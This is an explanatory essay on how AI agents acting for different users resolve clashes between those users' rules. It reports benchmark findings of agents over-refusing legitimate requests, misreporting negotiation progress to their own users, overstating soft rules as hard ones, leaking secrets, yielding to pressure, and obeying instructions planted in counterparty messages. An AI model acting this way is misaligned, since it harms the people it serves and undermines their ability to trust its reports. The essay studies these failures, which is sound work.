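# How AI agents acting for different users should resolve conflicts between their users' rules

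## How two agents' rules come into conflict

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps on its own, by reading messages, writing replies, filling in forms and spending money. Its principal, or user, is the person or organisation it acts for, and its counterparty is the person or agent it deals with. The principal's instructions and limits, such as a price ceiling or a subject to keep quiet about, form the agent's rule set. When agents of different principals trade, negotiate or work on the same document, their rule sets sometimes require incompatible things, and there has to be a way to decide which rule applies.

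Such meetings are becoming common. AI companies are rolling out agents that shop online for consumers, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Some retailers accept these agents, while others, including Amazon, block them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents completed real sales with each other. Anthropic had its model Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, turned each employee's answers into instructions for an agent, and let the agents trade on the office's Slack. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human intervention. The interviews took less than ten minutes, so most participants' rules were probably not very detailed. One participant wanted to come across as nice to colleagues, while another wanted hard bargaining and low opening offers. Because Anthropic ran the market and every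 agent in it, it could have imposed a solution to any dispute. Agents acting for strangers on the open internet have no common operator to do this, and Anthropic writes that policy and legal frameworks for agents that transact for people "simply don't exist yet".

### What goes into a rule set

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) built a benchmark of simulated haggling over matters such as refunds, hospital bills and second-hand goods. The simulated users' instructions are a reasonable example of what a rule set contains. Each user names a value that the agent may accept on its own and a worse value that it may never go beyond, and the agent must ask before accepting anything between the two. In 28% of the situations, the agent needs consent before it shares certain documents, and in 47% the user bans any mention of one sensitive fact. In 30%, the user tightens the limit partway through,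 so a rule set can change while the agents are still negotiating.

These instructions differ in how firmly they bind. An agent may not break a hard rule, whatever it is offered. A soft rule also binds the agent, but its user would give it up for enough in return. A preference doesn't bind the agent at all. If Ana likes silver laptops better than black ones, her agent can still serve her well by buying a cheap black one. The wording of an instruction doesn't reliably show which kind it is. People say "never" about things they would agree to for fifty dollars, and a shop policy that sounds negotiable may be required by a regulator. An agent that mistakes a soft rule for a hard one loses deals its user would have wanted, while one that mistakes a hard rule for a soft one commits its user to something they had ruled out.

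### No one above both agents

One agent serving several people is a different problem, and in one respect an easier one. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, study an assistant that takes instructions from several people at once. They write its task as choosing the action *a* that maximises

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

where Uᵢ(a) measures how well the action serves user *i*, and wᵢ is the weight that user carries. An explicit policy limits the actions on offer: the agent may not, for instance, satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a senior person's conflicting one. So when the chief executive orders a halt to new development and an engineer asks the agent to carry on with it, the answer follows from rank. Models still slip. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out its instructions correctly 86% of the time when the users' requests were compatible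 and 62% when they conflicted, though the stronger GLM-5.3 fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%.

All of this depends on someone outside the agent having set the weights. When two agents act for different principals, such as a buyer and a shop, nobody has ranked one principal above the other, and each agent answers only to its own.

Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, propose a protocol for such cases. They call a session multi-principal if two or more independent principals each have at least one agent in it and no principal has authority over the others' agents. Their example is a pair of engineers, Alice and Bob. Alice's agent sets out to fix a security bug in two files, while Bob's agent starts to reorganise the login code in the same two files and a third. Both agents have full editing rights, and neither engineer can give orders to both. (A real software team would have a manager. Two firms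 drafting a contract would not.)

Qian and colleagues name three ways in which this differs from a setting with one principal:

- There is no single decision-maker. Where one principal owns all the agents, any disagreement can go up to that principal, who decides. Here the answer has to come from agreement between the principals, from a policy they accepted beforehand, or from an arbiter they both accept.
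- Trust is limited. The other agent may follow different safety policies, tolerate different risks or have a reason to misreport the facts.
- Records have to hold across organisations, so that each principal can check for itself what happened, who decided it and on what information. A log that only one party can read does not do this.

Making each agent more obedient does not remove conflicts between their users' rules, because two perfectly loyal agents can still run into them. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates failures of control, where an agent departs from what its principal wants, from failures of cooperation, where faithful agents still reach a poor joint result. A clash between two rule sets is a failure of cooperation. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2.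 Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beach road. If the passengers value the routes the same way, each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does: it gets 6 rather than 0 when the other takes the beach road, and 3 rather than 2 when the other takes the motorway. Both therefore take the motorway and get 3 each, although splitting up would have given them 4 on average. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss to the principals can grow without limit even when every agent does exactly what its principal wants.

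### Ana, Ben and the laptop

Ana wants a used laptop, and Ben's shop has one. Both leave the dealing to an agent, with these rules:

| Matter | Ana's rule | Ben's rule | Can one sale satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Nobody may keep a record of the conversation | Keep every sales conversation for 90 days | No |
| Returns | Never buy without a right of return | Sell used goods without return | No |
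| Price | Never reveal the maximum of $600 | Never sell below $450 | Yes, at any price from $450 to $600 |

Ana's and Ben's price rules do not conflict, even though price is where their interests are most obviously opposed. Ana wants to pay little and Ben wants to charge a lot, but every price from $450 to $600 respects both limits, and Ben's agent can sell above $450 without learning Ana's limit. Keeping that limit secret also benefits Ana. In Liu's simulation, a careful scripted agent won on average 70% of the gain available to its user. When Liu added one sentence revealing the user's limit and changed nothing else, the gain fell to zero. This is the worst case, because Liu's scripted counterparty exploits such a slip more fully than today's language models usually do.

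A norm conflict occurs when no available joint action satisfies every rule that applies. If A is the set of available joint actions that respect Ana's rules and B is the set that respect Ben's, their rules conflict when A and B have no member in common. Any price between $450 and $600 satisfies both users' rules, but there is no such overlap on records or returns. On records, for example, Ana's rules allow only conversations that leave no record, while Ben's require one.

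The conflict over returns lasts only while both sides want the sale, because a buyer who abandons the purchase hasn't bought anything without a right of return. The conflict over records starts with the first message, and abandoning the purchase after that doesn't resolve it. Even a discussion about whether to keep a record is a sales conversation, so Ben's rule requires his shop to keep a record of it and Ana's rule requires the shop to discard that record.

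Agents can negotiate prices more easily than rules, because they can adjust a price in small steps and each may agree to any price within its limit. If Ana's no-record rule is hard, her agent has no authority to waive it for a discount of any size. Ben's rule covers all his customers, so an exception for Ana may harm him more than one sale helps him. The next buyer can ask for the same exception, and his file will have a gap if a dispute comes up. The two rules also protect different things, her privacy and his evidence, and there is no reason to expect a midpoint between them to protect either one.

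Ana's return rule has a counterpart in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases that agents make. In its first version, the sample instruction, from a user who wants "cool red shoes", includes a refundability requirement set to true. Under version 0.2, which AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes, a user who will be away signs the conditions her agent must meet, and a shop that doubts it can meet them can require her to come back and confirm. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* so far defines two types of condition on the purchase itself, a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable items. Refundability is no longer included, even though the sample shop's checkout states a 30-day return policy. The standard allows new types of condition, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the shop to check the purchase against every condition the user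 signed and return an error if one fails. If a refundability condition were added, that check would catch the clash between Ana and Ben over returns, but it would stop the sale without resolving the clash.

### How the conflict can end

One rule may give way, so that either Ben's agent deletes the conversation or Ana's agent accepts that the shop keeps it. Both rules may change. Ben could offer seven days for returns and keep the conversation for only those seven days, which gives each of them part of what they asked for. A third rule, such as a consumer law or the terms of the marketplace where the agents met, may override both. Or the agents may not reach a deal, and the laptop goes unsold.

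Sometimes the right outcome is no deal. If the laptop is worth $600 to Ana and $450 to Ben, the sale creates $150 of value for them to share. If the rules they would have to give up matter more to them than that $150, they are better off not trading. In 10% of the scenarios in Liu's benchmark, no agreement fits the user's final limits, and an agent passes only by walking away.

### What a good method has to do

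Rosenschein and Zlotkin called their 1994 book on automated negotiation *Rules of Encounter* because, according to *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), "the rules, not the negotiators, are the designed object". The same reasoning applies to Ana's and Ben's agents. Different companies may have built them, and neither side can redesign the other's agent, so any improvement that covers both has to come from the method they use to settle a clash. Five tests help to judge such a method.

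A method for resolving conflicts between agents' rules should reach agreement when both sides could gain. A method that ends negotiations at every conflict is safe but nearly useless, as is an agent that refuses too much. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models that represented a principal while a counterparty probed and pressured them. Nine failed their principal in at most about 20% of trials, but three failed in more than half, almost entirely because they refused legitimate requests.

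It should also keep each agent faithful to its user, which a count of closed deals does not measure. Across the 17 open-weight models that Liu tested, 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty to the user: the agent exceeded the user's limit, acted without a required permission, or disclosed confidential information. Liu ran these models with little or no extended reasoning, so the rate may be lower in other setups. In an example from Li and Shi, a woman asking $15,000 for her car tells her agent to keep her $12,000 minimum private. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent reveals the $12,000 minimum, and after one ultimatum it says it can accept $11,500.

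A good method is hard to exploit. If the method always keeps hard rules and gives up soft ones, Ben gains by calling every rule hard, and Ana's agent cannot read his instructions to check. Cruder tricks also work. In Liu's tests, models obeyed instructions planted in the counterparty's message in 5% to 57% of cases, depending on the model.

Predictability matters because Ana has to decide what to entrust to her agent before it meets anyone, so she should be able to tell which of her rules might give way, and to whom. If the models settle each conflict by their own judgement, she has little basis for predicting this. Yang and colleagues warn that without an explicit rule for settling conflicts, a model may side with whoever words a request most assertively. Predictability makes the previous test harder to meet, though, because a party that knows the method in advance can write its rules to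 take advantage of it.

Last, the method should be fair to outsiders, the people affected by the deal who have no agent in the conversation. If the laptop turns out to be stolen, its owner would want Ben's 90-day record, though Ana and Ben might both have been content to do without it. In their benchmark, Li and Shi score a related failure, where an agent acting for one witness to an incident names the other witnesses.

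## What an agent may concede and whether it keeps its user's rules

When Ana's and Ben's rules conflict over the laptop, either agent could resolve this by giving up one of its user's rules if it has the power to do so, which lawyers call authority. The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, has detailed rules about where authority comes from and who bears the loss when an agent exceeds it. Courts developed those rules for brokers, ships' captains and shop staff, and lawyers disagree about how well they fit software.

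### Actual and apparent authority

An agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, from what its principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. Ana's instruction to pay up to $600 gives her agent express authority. If she sends the agent to buy a laptop, it also has implied authority to agree to an ordinary delivery date, because anyone who asks for a laptop expects that. Actual authority depends only on what passes between Ana and her agent, so Ben may not know its limits.

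An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief goes back to something the principal did. A shop owner who puts an assistant behind the counter leads customers to think that the assistant can sell at the marked price. A sale at that price binds the shop even if the owner has privately told the assistant to sell nothing that day. But an assistant does not gain authority to sell the building by claiming to have it.

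If an agent has neither actual nor apparent authority, the deal does not bind the principal unless the principal approves it afterwards. If the agent has only apparent authority, the deal binds the principal, who has to recover any loss from the agent.

Suppose Ana's agent pays $650 for the laptop when it had no actual authority to go above $600. Ben saw only an agent with a working means of payment, which Ana had supplied, so a court that applied these rules could well hold her to the price. She could protect herself by telling Ben about the limit beforehand, but then his agent would ask for the full $600. By contrast, announcing her rules on returns and records does her little harm, and once Ben knows that her agent cannot waive them, he can't rely on a waiver.

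### Do these rules fit software?

The American Law Institute set out both definitions in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law. It also says there that a computer program cannot legally be an agent. It treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, so a malfunction has the same consequences for the user as it would with any other tool.

There are good reasons for this. A legal agent agrees to act for the principal, owes the principal loyalty and can pay damages. Software cannot agree to anything in law and owns nothing, so Ana can't recover her extra $50 from it. Actual authority also depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and it is unclear how a court should apply that test to a language model.

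These objections seem to matter more for the agent's own duties than for which deals bind the user. A court can ask how a reasonable person would have read Ana's instructions without deciding whether her agent believes anything. Apparent authority requires even less, since it depends on what Ben believed and what Ana did to cause that belief.

Whether the law treats an AI agent as a tool or applies agency law matters when the agent breaks its user's rules. If the agent is only a tool, the laptop purchase counts as Ana's own, and she cannot object that the agent lacked authority. Under agency law, she could escape the deal if Ben should have realised that the agent had exceeded its authority. The law of fraud and mistake would still help her in some of these cases, but the rules on mistake are narrow. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to undo automated cryptocurrency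 trades for mistake, even though they were made at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the winning side's programmer knew when writing the software, and found no awareness that anyone would be trading by mistake. That approach suits software that applies fixed rules, but it suits language models less well because no programmer chooses the prices they offer.

Businesses have had little success in denying responsibility for their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying, which the airline's policy did not allow. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. It treated the chatbot's answer as the airline's own careless misstatement, so it did not need to discuss whether the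 chatbot had authority to act for the airline.

### Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing each step. Every US state except New York has adopted the act. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed the agents' actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

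So Ana cannot get out of the purchase just because she never saw the conversation. But Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to other law. It does not settle whether an agent that broke its instructions still binds its user, or whether Ana's return rule or Ben's no-return rule is part of the deal. In their commentary, the Act's drafters called electronic agents tools and held users responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that learn and act autonomously, and suggested that courts could adapt the definition of an electronic agent if such programs appeared.

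Section 10 of the Act gives a person a way to undo an error they make while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the program offered no chance to correct it. This may help a customer who types 10 instead of 1, but it probably would not help Ana, because her agent made the error.

### The counterparty's rules are information

Whichever view a court takes, authority over Ana's agent comes from Ana. Ben cannot enlarge it, and neither can his agent. When Ben's agent announces that the shop keeps every sales conversation for 90 days, Ana's agent learns what will happen if it goes on talking. It has not received an order to consent. It can leave, ask Ana, or accept the record if Ana has allowed that. In the same way, Ana's no-record rule gives Ben's agent a reason to expect trouble but no duty to delete anything. (A law that binds both sides is another matter.)

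An agent may therefore waive only what its user has allowed it to waive. Where the instructions don't cover an ordinary detail of the task, such as the delivery date, the agent has implied authority to decide it. That authority is hard to extend to a rule the user chose to write down. Ana's agent might predict, perhaps correctly, that she would accept the 90-day record for $40 off, but if she made this a hard rule, the agent still needs her approval.

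OpenAI takes a similar position in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, its models follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Another person's agent is not part of that chain. The first version of the Spec, from May 2024, required models to treat any instructions inside quoted text, attachments or tool outputs "as information rather than instructions", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. A message from Ben's agent would often reach Ana's agent in one of these forms.

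OpenAI reorganised the Spec on October 29, 2026, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, though the new emphasis on judgement could have loosened the rule on waivers. The revised list of risks includes manipulation by third parties. A model should consider how its user might respond after more thought, and raise the point where appropriate, but it should not treat its prediction "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI also forbids models from getting round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. If Ana has told her agent not to keep a transcript, it shouldn't ask Ben's agent to keep one.

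Agents also have to decide what to tell outsiders. In one example, a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing the restaurant, having mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation. Loupia (2026) reports in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* that the model should leave the pregnancy out, even though the user never wrote a rule about it.

### What an agent owes the other side

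An agent that takes no orders from Ben still owes him some honesty and care. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the Spec's five values include honesty, which means being truthful about what the model knows and does, and care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. In a sale, those people include the seller. These broad statements leave open how far a model may bluff for its user.

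Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more specific. It distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from everyone else in a conversation. In one example, Claude negotiates for a person against an AI agent acting for someone else. Claude should treat that agent's instructions as information. It should be courteous if the agent is courteous, and may become suspicious if the agent turns hostile. Claude should be honest and considerate towards a human counterparty, but should not represent that person's interests. The constitution also tells Claude not to deceive third parties on a principal's behalf.

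On a plain reading, Ana's agent may refuse to state her maximum, but it may not claim that her maximum is $500. This is stricter than the standard for American lawyers. Under the commentary to the American Bar Association's model rules, a statement about the price a client would accept is not ordinarily a statement of material fact, so a lawyer may bluff about it.

Honesty of this kind can cost the user money. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's account of training two versions of Claude. Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and found that this training had contributed to dishonest behaviour. It removed the training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but "more susceptible to scammers" and worse at negotiating good deals. An honest agent need not have these weaknesses, since it can keep a secret without lying, but the training that made Opus 4.7 tougher may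 also have taught it that deception works.

Written guidance also doesn't guarantee that agents will follow it. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Experiments have to test how well agents keep their users' rules.

### Price limits

Price limits are the easiest rules to test, because a single number shows whether the agent kept them. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 real products, drawn from a set of vehicles, electronics and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget and had instructions to reject any deal above it, while the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and had instructions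 to reject any deal below it.

The researchers used five budgets, from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, the buyer's and seller's limits form a norm conflict. If a laptop costs the shop $450, the buyer can spend at most $360, but the seller can't accept less than $450. No price satisfies both rules, so the agents should end the negotiation without a deal.

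Some agents made a deal anyway. Across all budgets, buyers overspent at rates from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Sellers went below cost at rates from 0.31% for o4-mini to 7.91% for Qwen2.5-7B. No model overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price. At the lowest budget, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of selling below cost reached almost 18.5%, and o4-mini, which kept its limit at every other budget, sometimes broke it. An agent that keeps a rule when there is plenty of room for a deal may still break it when the rule blocks the deal.

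Generous limits caused a different problem. Agents with higher budgets bargained less, and the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Some agents revealed the budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the retail price. A user who lets an agent spend more than the purchase requires may therefore pay a higher price.

All nine models are now old, and the weakest made many of the errors, so today's agents probably make fewer simple numerical errors. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated the wholesale costs and judged when the agents had reached a deal, which adds some noise to the results.

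### Secrets

An agent can break a secrecy rule without stating the secret. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) presents 200 negotiations in which three to seven agents, each with its own user, have to agree on one proposal within ten rounds. The tasks include allocating resources and deciding admissions. In one, officials and companies negotiate over connecting renewable energy to the grid, and a public commissioner's agent lets slip that a large new project makes a deal urgent.

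The agents in MAGPIE are not trying to trick one another. In one condition, the researchers told each agent which facts to keep private and the penalty for disclosing them. In the other, each agent had to work out for itself what was sensitive. GPT-5 then read each conversation and judged whether an outsider could infer the private facts.

| Model | Private facts leaked when the agent had instructions to keep them | Private facts leaked without such instructions |
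|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4 | 56.0% | 61.4% |

Telling an agent to keep a secret reduced leaks by only 4 to 10 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives GPT-5's leak rate with explicit instructions as 35.1%, but the detailed results give 25.0%.) Most leaks were hints. With instructions, GPT-5 fully disclosed 5% of the private facts and partly disclosed another 20%. A hint can be enough, since a seller who hears that a buyer is "under some time pressure" can take advantage of that without knowing the exact date.

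GPT-4 agents reached unanimous agreement less often with privacy instructions (9.2% of negotiations) than without them (13.5%). Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never reached it, with or without the instructions. Proposals also tended to meet more of the task's requirements when more private information had leaked. Juneja and colleagues partly built this trade-off between privacy and task success into the test by choosing private facts that matter to the solution and making sure each task could be solved if everyone knew them. Real negotiations often involve such facts too, and judging these agents only by completed tasks would tend to favor those that leaked.

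These models are also old by now. MAGPIE's findings may still apply to newer ones, though, because its leaks came from cooperation gone wrong rather than arithmetic errors, so better reasoning alone may not prevent them.

### Pressure and refusal

A hostile counterparty makes the job harder. PrincipalBench, which Li and Shi published in June 2026, has 75 test items in which a simulated counterparty probes, flatters or threatens to leave. Li works for Pine AI, a company that sells agents for phone disputes such as bill negotiation, and so has a commercial interest in the problem. The benchmark covers six kinds of failure, which the laptop sale can illustrate:

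| Failure | What Ana's agent might do |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Reveal that her maximum is $600 |
| Capitulation | Drop her demand for a right of return after an ultimatum |
| Posture | Mention that she is keen to buy, which weakens her position without revealing a number |
| Authoring | Keep the maximum out of the chat but put it in an email it drafts |
| Moderation | Disclose something confidential about a third person |
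| Over-refusal | Refuse to summarise Ana's own notes for her |

The last of these prevents an agent from scoring well by refusing every request. Such an agent would leak nothing, so it would get a perfect score on a test that measured only leaks.

For the main comparison, Li and Shi tested 13 models on 36 of the items under three conditions: no loyalty instructions, a prompt about loyalty, and the same prompt with a tag showing whether each message came from the user or an outsider. Software searched the conversations for the withheld facts, and language models judged whether the agent had failed its user.

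The nine models that failed least, which the researchers call selective, leaked in 12% of conversations and wrongly refused or missed a legitimate request in 14%. The three that failed most, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B, leaked in only 3% but wrongly refused in 67%. GLM-4.6 came in between. On 24 new items, leaks rose to 18% among the selective models and wrongful refusals rose to 82% among the others. Qwen3-32B was selective although it comes from the same developer as Qwen3.5-27B, so the difference seems to depend on how a particular model was trained.

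The loyalty prompt sensibly tells the agent to treat the counterparty as a stranger whose urgency and credentials may be tactics. The agent should also decline without naming what it is withholding, because "I can't share their medical history" reveals that there is something to share. Its offers should stay inside the user's private limit without reaching it, and if it has permission to add $50 once, it should hold that back from its opening offer.

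The prompt's advice helped surprisingly little. Claude Sonnet failed in 19% of conversations without the prompt and 19.4% of all conversations, although Li and Shi credit the prompt with keeping the overall rate that low. The prompt had no overall effect across the selective models, although Qwen3-32B's failure rate fell from 25% to 12% in one run. It made the over-refusing models worse, and GPT-5-mini's failure rate rose from 44% to 76%. Agents sometimes refused unnecessarily because they mistook their own user for the stranger. In a separate set of 12 items designed to provoke this mistake, agents made it nine times with the prompt alone and three times with the tag added.

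Li and Shi then tried to fix the problem through training. They taught small models to imitate a larger one that had the loyalty prompt, repeated the training several times, and also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. They could reduce leaks or refusals, but no version did well on both. They conclude that the trade-off is a structural limit. That seems too strong, because most of the training experiments used 8-billion-parameter models and a few dozen test items. Several of the 13 models, including GPT-5, are now well behind the best available. Li and Shi also did not test the same models on ordinary tasks, so the refusals may reflect general caution more than confusion about whom the agent serves.

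Still, the trade-off makes sense, because an agent sees only messages, and an innocent question about delivery can look much like an attempt to learn Ana's deadline. An agent that is more suspicious of such questions will refuse more of the innocent ones.

### What agents tell each side about the rules

An agent can respect its user's limits and still misdescribe them. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models to see what changes when the user stays involved. When the user was absent, the agent received the user's preferences in its instructions. When the user was present, the agent had to ask for those preferences, could consult the user privately during the negotiation, and needed the user's consent to the final deal. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user.

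Agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. Most of the gain came from information the user provided. The gain disappeared when the simulated user gave only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", but it was 7.0% when a proper conversation came before the stock replies.

The agents also began to overstate their users' rules. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed constraint in 17.35% of negotiations with a user present, up from 2.92% without one. In one case the user had called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable, turning a soft rule into a hard one without permission. Overstating rules in this way was only weakly related to the payout.

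Ben already had a reason to call every rule hard. If his agent might also exaggerate without his knowledge, a method that relies on agents to report which rules are hard is even weaker.

Agents also misled their own users. In 14.3% of negotiations with a user present, an agent misreported the state of the talks, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or invented urgency. In one game, a buyer's agent urged its user to accept by falsely claiming that the seller had refused to lower the price. Similar behaviour towards the counterparty, such as misstating earlier offers or inventing rival buyers, rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. Longer conversations explained only about a third of that increase, and misleading users or counterparties did not improve the payout.

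The average covers large differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its user in 50.0% of negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 in 16.3% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%. Most of the eight models date from 2026, so this evidence is more recent than the rest, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The comparison is imperfect because having the user present also changes how the agent learns the preferences. An agent that has to work them out from a conversation has more chances to get them wrong. Real users might also notice false reports that a simulated user misses.

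### Giving way without permission

Suppose Ben's agent asks three times for consent to the 90-day record, and Ana's agent finally agrees. If Ana had not allowed this concession, her agent has broken her rule without resolving its conflict with Ben's. She may still have to accept the result, since Ben had reason to trust her agent. From the outside, the deal looks the same as one she had allowed, because in both cases the sale goes through and the shop keeps the conversation.

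Every method of resolution, whether a priority ordering, a choice of one governing rule set or a bargain, can work only if each agent keeps its user's rule until the method requires it to yield. If Ana's agent yields to persistence, Ben can just keep asking, so he has no reason to accept a method that might decide against him.

A test of any method should therefore check who authorised each concession. It should also include cases in which no deal is possible, since Zhu and colleagues' agents broke rules in those cases that they had otherwise kept. Some rules are also safer outside the agent's control. If Ana's bank refuses payments above $600, no argument from Ben's agent can raise the limit. But the bank cannot stop her agent from revealing that limit or agreeing to a record. The surest way to protect a secret is to tell the agent less. Ana could authorise $520 and have the agent ask her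 before going higher. A leak of that figure would cost her less than a leak of the full $600.

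## Detecting a conflict and ranking rules by priority

Before Ana's and Ben's agents can settle a conflict, at least one of them has to notice it. Computer scientists have studied both steps in norm-governed agents, which are programs that act under explicit rules, or norms. Most of this research predates today's language models, and its agents read rules written in logical notation instead of English. The notation is still useful because it shows exactly where two rules overlap.

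### Writing rules so that software can compare them

Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments*, write each norm as a rule with three times attached: when somebody declared it, when it takes effect and when it expires. The rule is an obligation (O), a permission (P) or a prohibition (F, for forbidden). It names an agent and its role, an act, and any conditions on the act. Without the roles and times, the two record-keeping rules look like this:

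Ana: F(anyone, keep(c, d)) if c is a conversation with Ana

Ben: O(Ben's shop, keep(c, d)) if c is a sales conversation and d ≤ 90

Here keep(c, d) means still having a record of conversation c when it is d days old. A prohibition conflicts with an obligation if the two rules pass three checks:

- The acts match. The software looks for values that make both rules about the same agent doing the same thing. "Anyone" can stand for Ben's shop, and both rules concern keeping a record.
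- The conditions can hold together. A conversation with Ana can also be a sales conversation, and it can be less than 90 days old.
- The rules are in force at the same time.

Kollingbaum and colleagues use the same test for a prohibition and a permission.

The test can raise false alarms. In Kollingbaum and colleagues' main example, one norm obliges an agent to place a sensor on a grid, at a position from 10 to 50 across and 5 to 45 up. Another norm forbids positions from 5 to 60 across and 15 to 40 up. The two areas overlap, so the software reports a conflict. But an agent that only has to place the sensor somewhere in the required area could choose 20 across and 10 up without breaking either norm. Kollingbaum and colleagues treat an obligation as covering every position in its area, though they admit that people usually mean any one position. Their reading is right for Ben's rule, because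 he wants a record of every sales conversation.

The test can also miss conflicts, because it matches acts by name. If Ben had written "store a transcript", the software would not have matched it to "keep a record". Kollingbaum and colleagues deal with this by adding statements about which acts amount to which others. They call a conflict that depends on such a statement indirect. Similar statements cover delegation. If Ben's shop hires a chat company to handle its sales, the duty to keep records passes to that company and still conflicts with Ana's rule.

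No one writing these statements can think of all of them, but a language model could supply many, such as "a transcript is a record." It could also translate users' plain English into the notation, but a misreading there would make the exact comparison that follows worthless.

### Types of conflict

The legal philosopher Alf Ross distinguished three kinds of overlap in 1958. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, define them by the acts each rule covers:

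| Ross's name | How the rules overlap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total-total | Both rules cover exactly the same acts | "Keep this chat" and "Don't keep this chat" |
| Total-partial | One rule covers everything the other covers, and more | "Share no documents" and "Send the receipt" |
| Intersection | The rules share some acts, and each also covers others | Ana's and Ben's record rules |

Ana's rule also covers her conversations with other shops, and Ben's also covers his other customers. This will matter in deciding which rule is more specific.

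Hill (1987), in *A Functional Taxonomy of Normative Conflict*, argued that lawyers and philosophers defined conflict too narrowly. They usually asked whether one person could obey both rules. Hill held that two rules conflict whenever one stops the other from serving its purpose, and distinguished three types of conflict.

Two duties contradict each other when nobody can carry out both. In 1840, for example, one authority ordered an English sheriff to hand over the proceeds of a sale, and another ordered the sheriff to keep them. More often, duties conflict only because of the circumstances. Hill imagines a bus driver whose timetable allows 70 minutes for a route that takes 75 minutes to drive safely.

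A collision involves at least one permission or legal power, and arises only if someone uses that permission or power. Suppose Ben lets his agent give students 20% off but forbids it to sell any laptop below $450. The two rules collide if the agent gives a student the discount on a $500 laptop, because the price would fall to $400.

A competition is a conflict between the rules of separate systems. In Hill's example, a married couple from a state where spouses may sue each other have a car accident in a state where they may not. Their home court has to decide which state's law to apply.

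The clash between Ana and Ben is closest to a competition, since each makes rules independently. Research on software agents has mostly left out this type of conflict. Braga, Haeusler and Santos applied Hill's types to software in *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017). They wrote a contradiction as O(a) ∧ O(¬a), a duty both to do a and not to do it, and one form of collision as O(¬a) ∧ P(a), a duty not to do a together with permission to do it. They left out competition because they were studying conflicts within one system. Olson and colleagues also consider one person's rules at a time, and leave combining different people's rules to future work. Hill suggested that the methods courts use for competitions might help with conflicts in general, and *Normative Conflict in Legal Systems*, a longer study, applies them to collisions and contradictions too.

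### Narrowing one rule

When the software finds an overlap, it removes the overlap by narrowing one of the rules, which Kollingbaum and colleagues call curtailment. For each condition in the unchanged rule, the software makes a copy of the other rule and adds the reverse of that condition. In the sensor example, narrowing the prohibition leaves two smaller forbidden areas, one from 5 up to 10 across and the other from just above 50 to 60.

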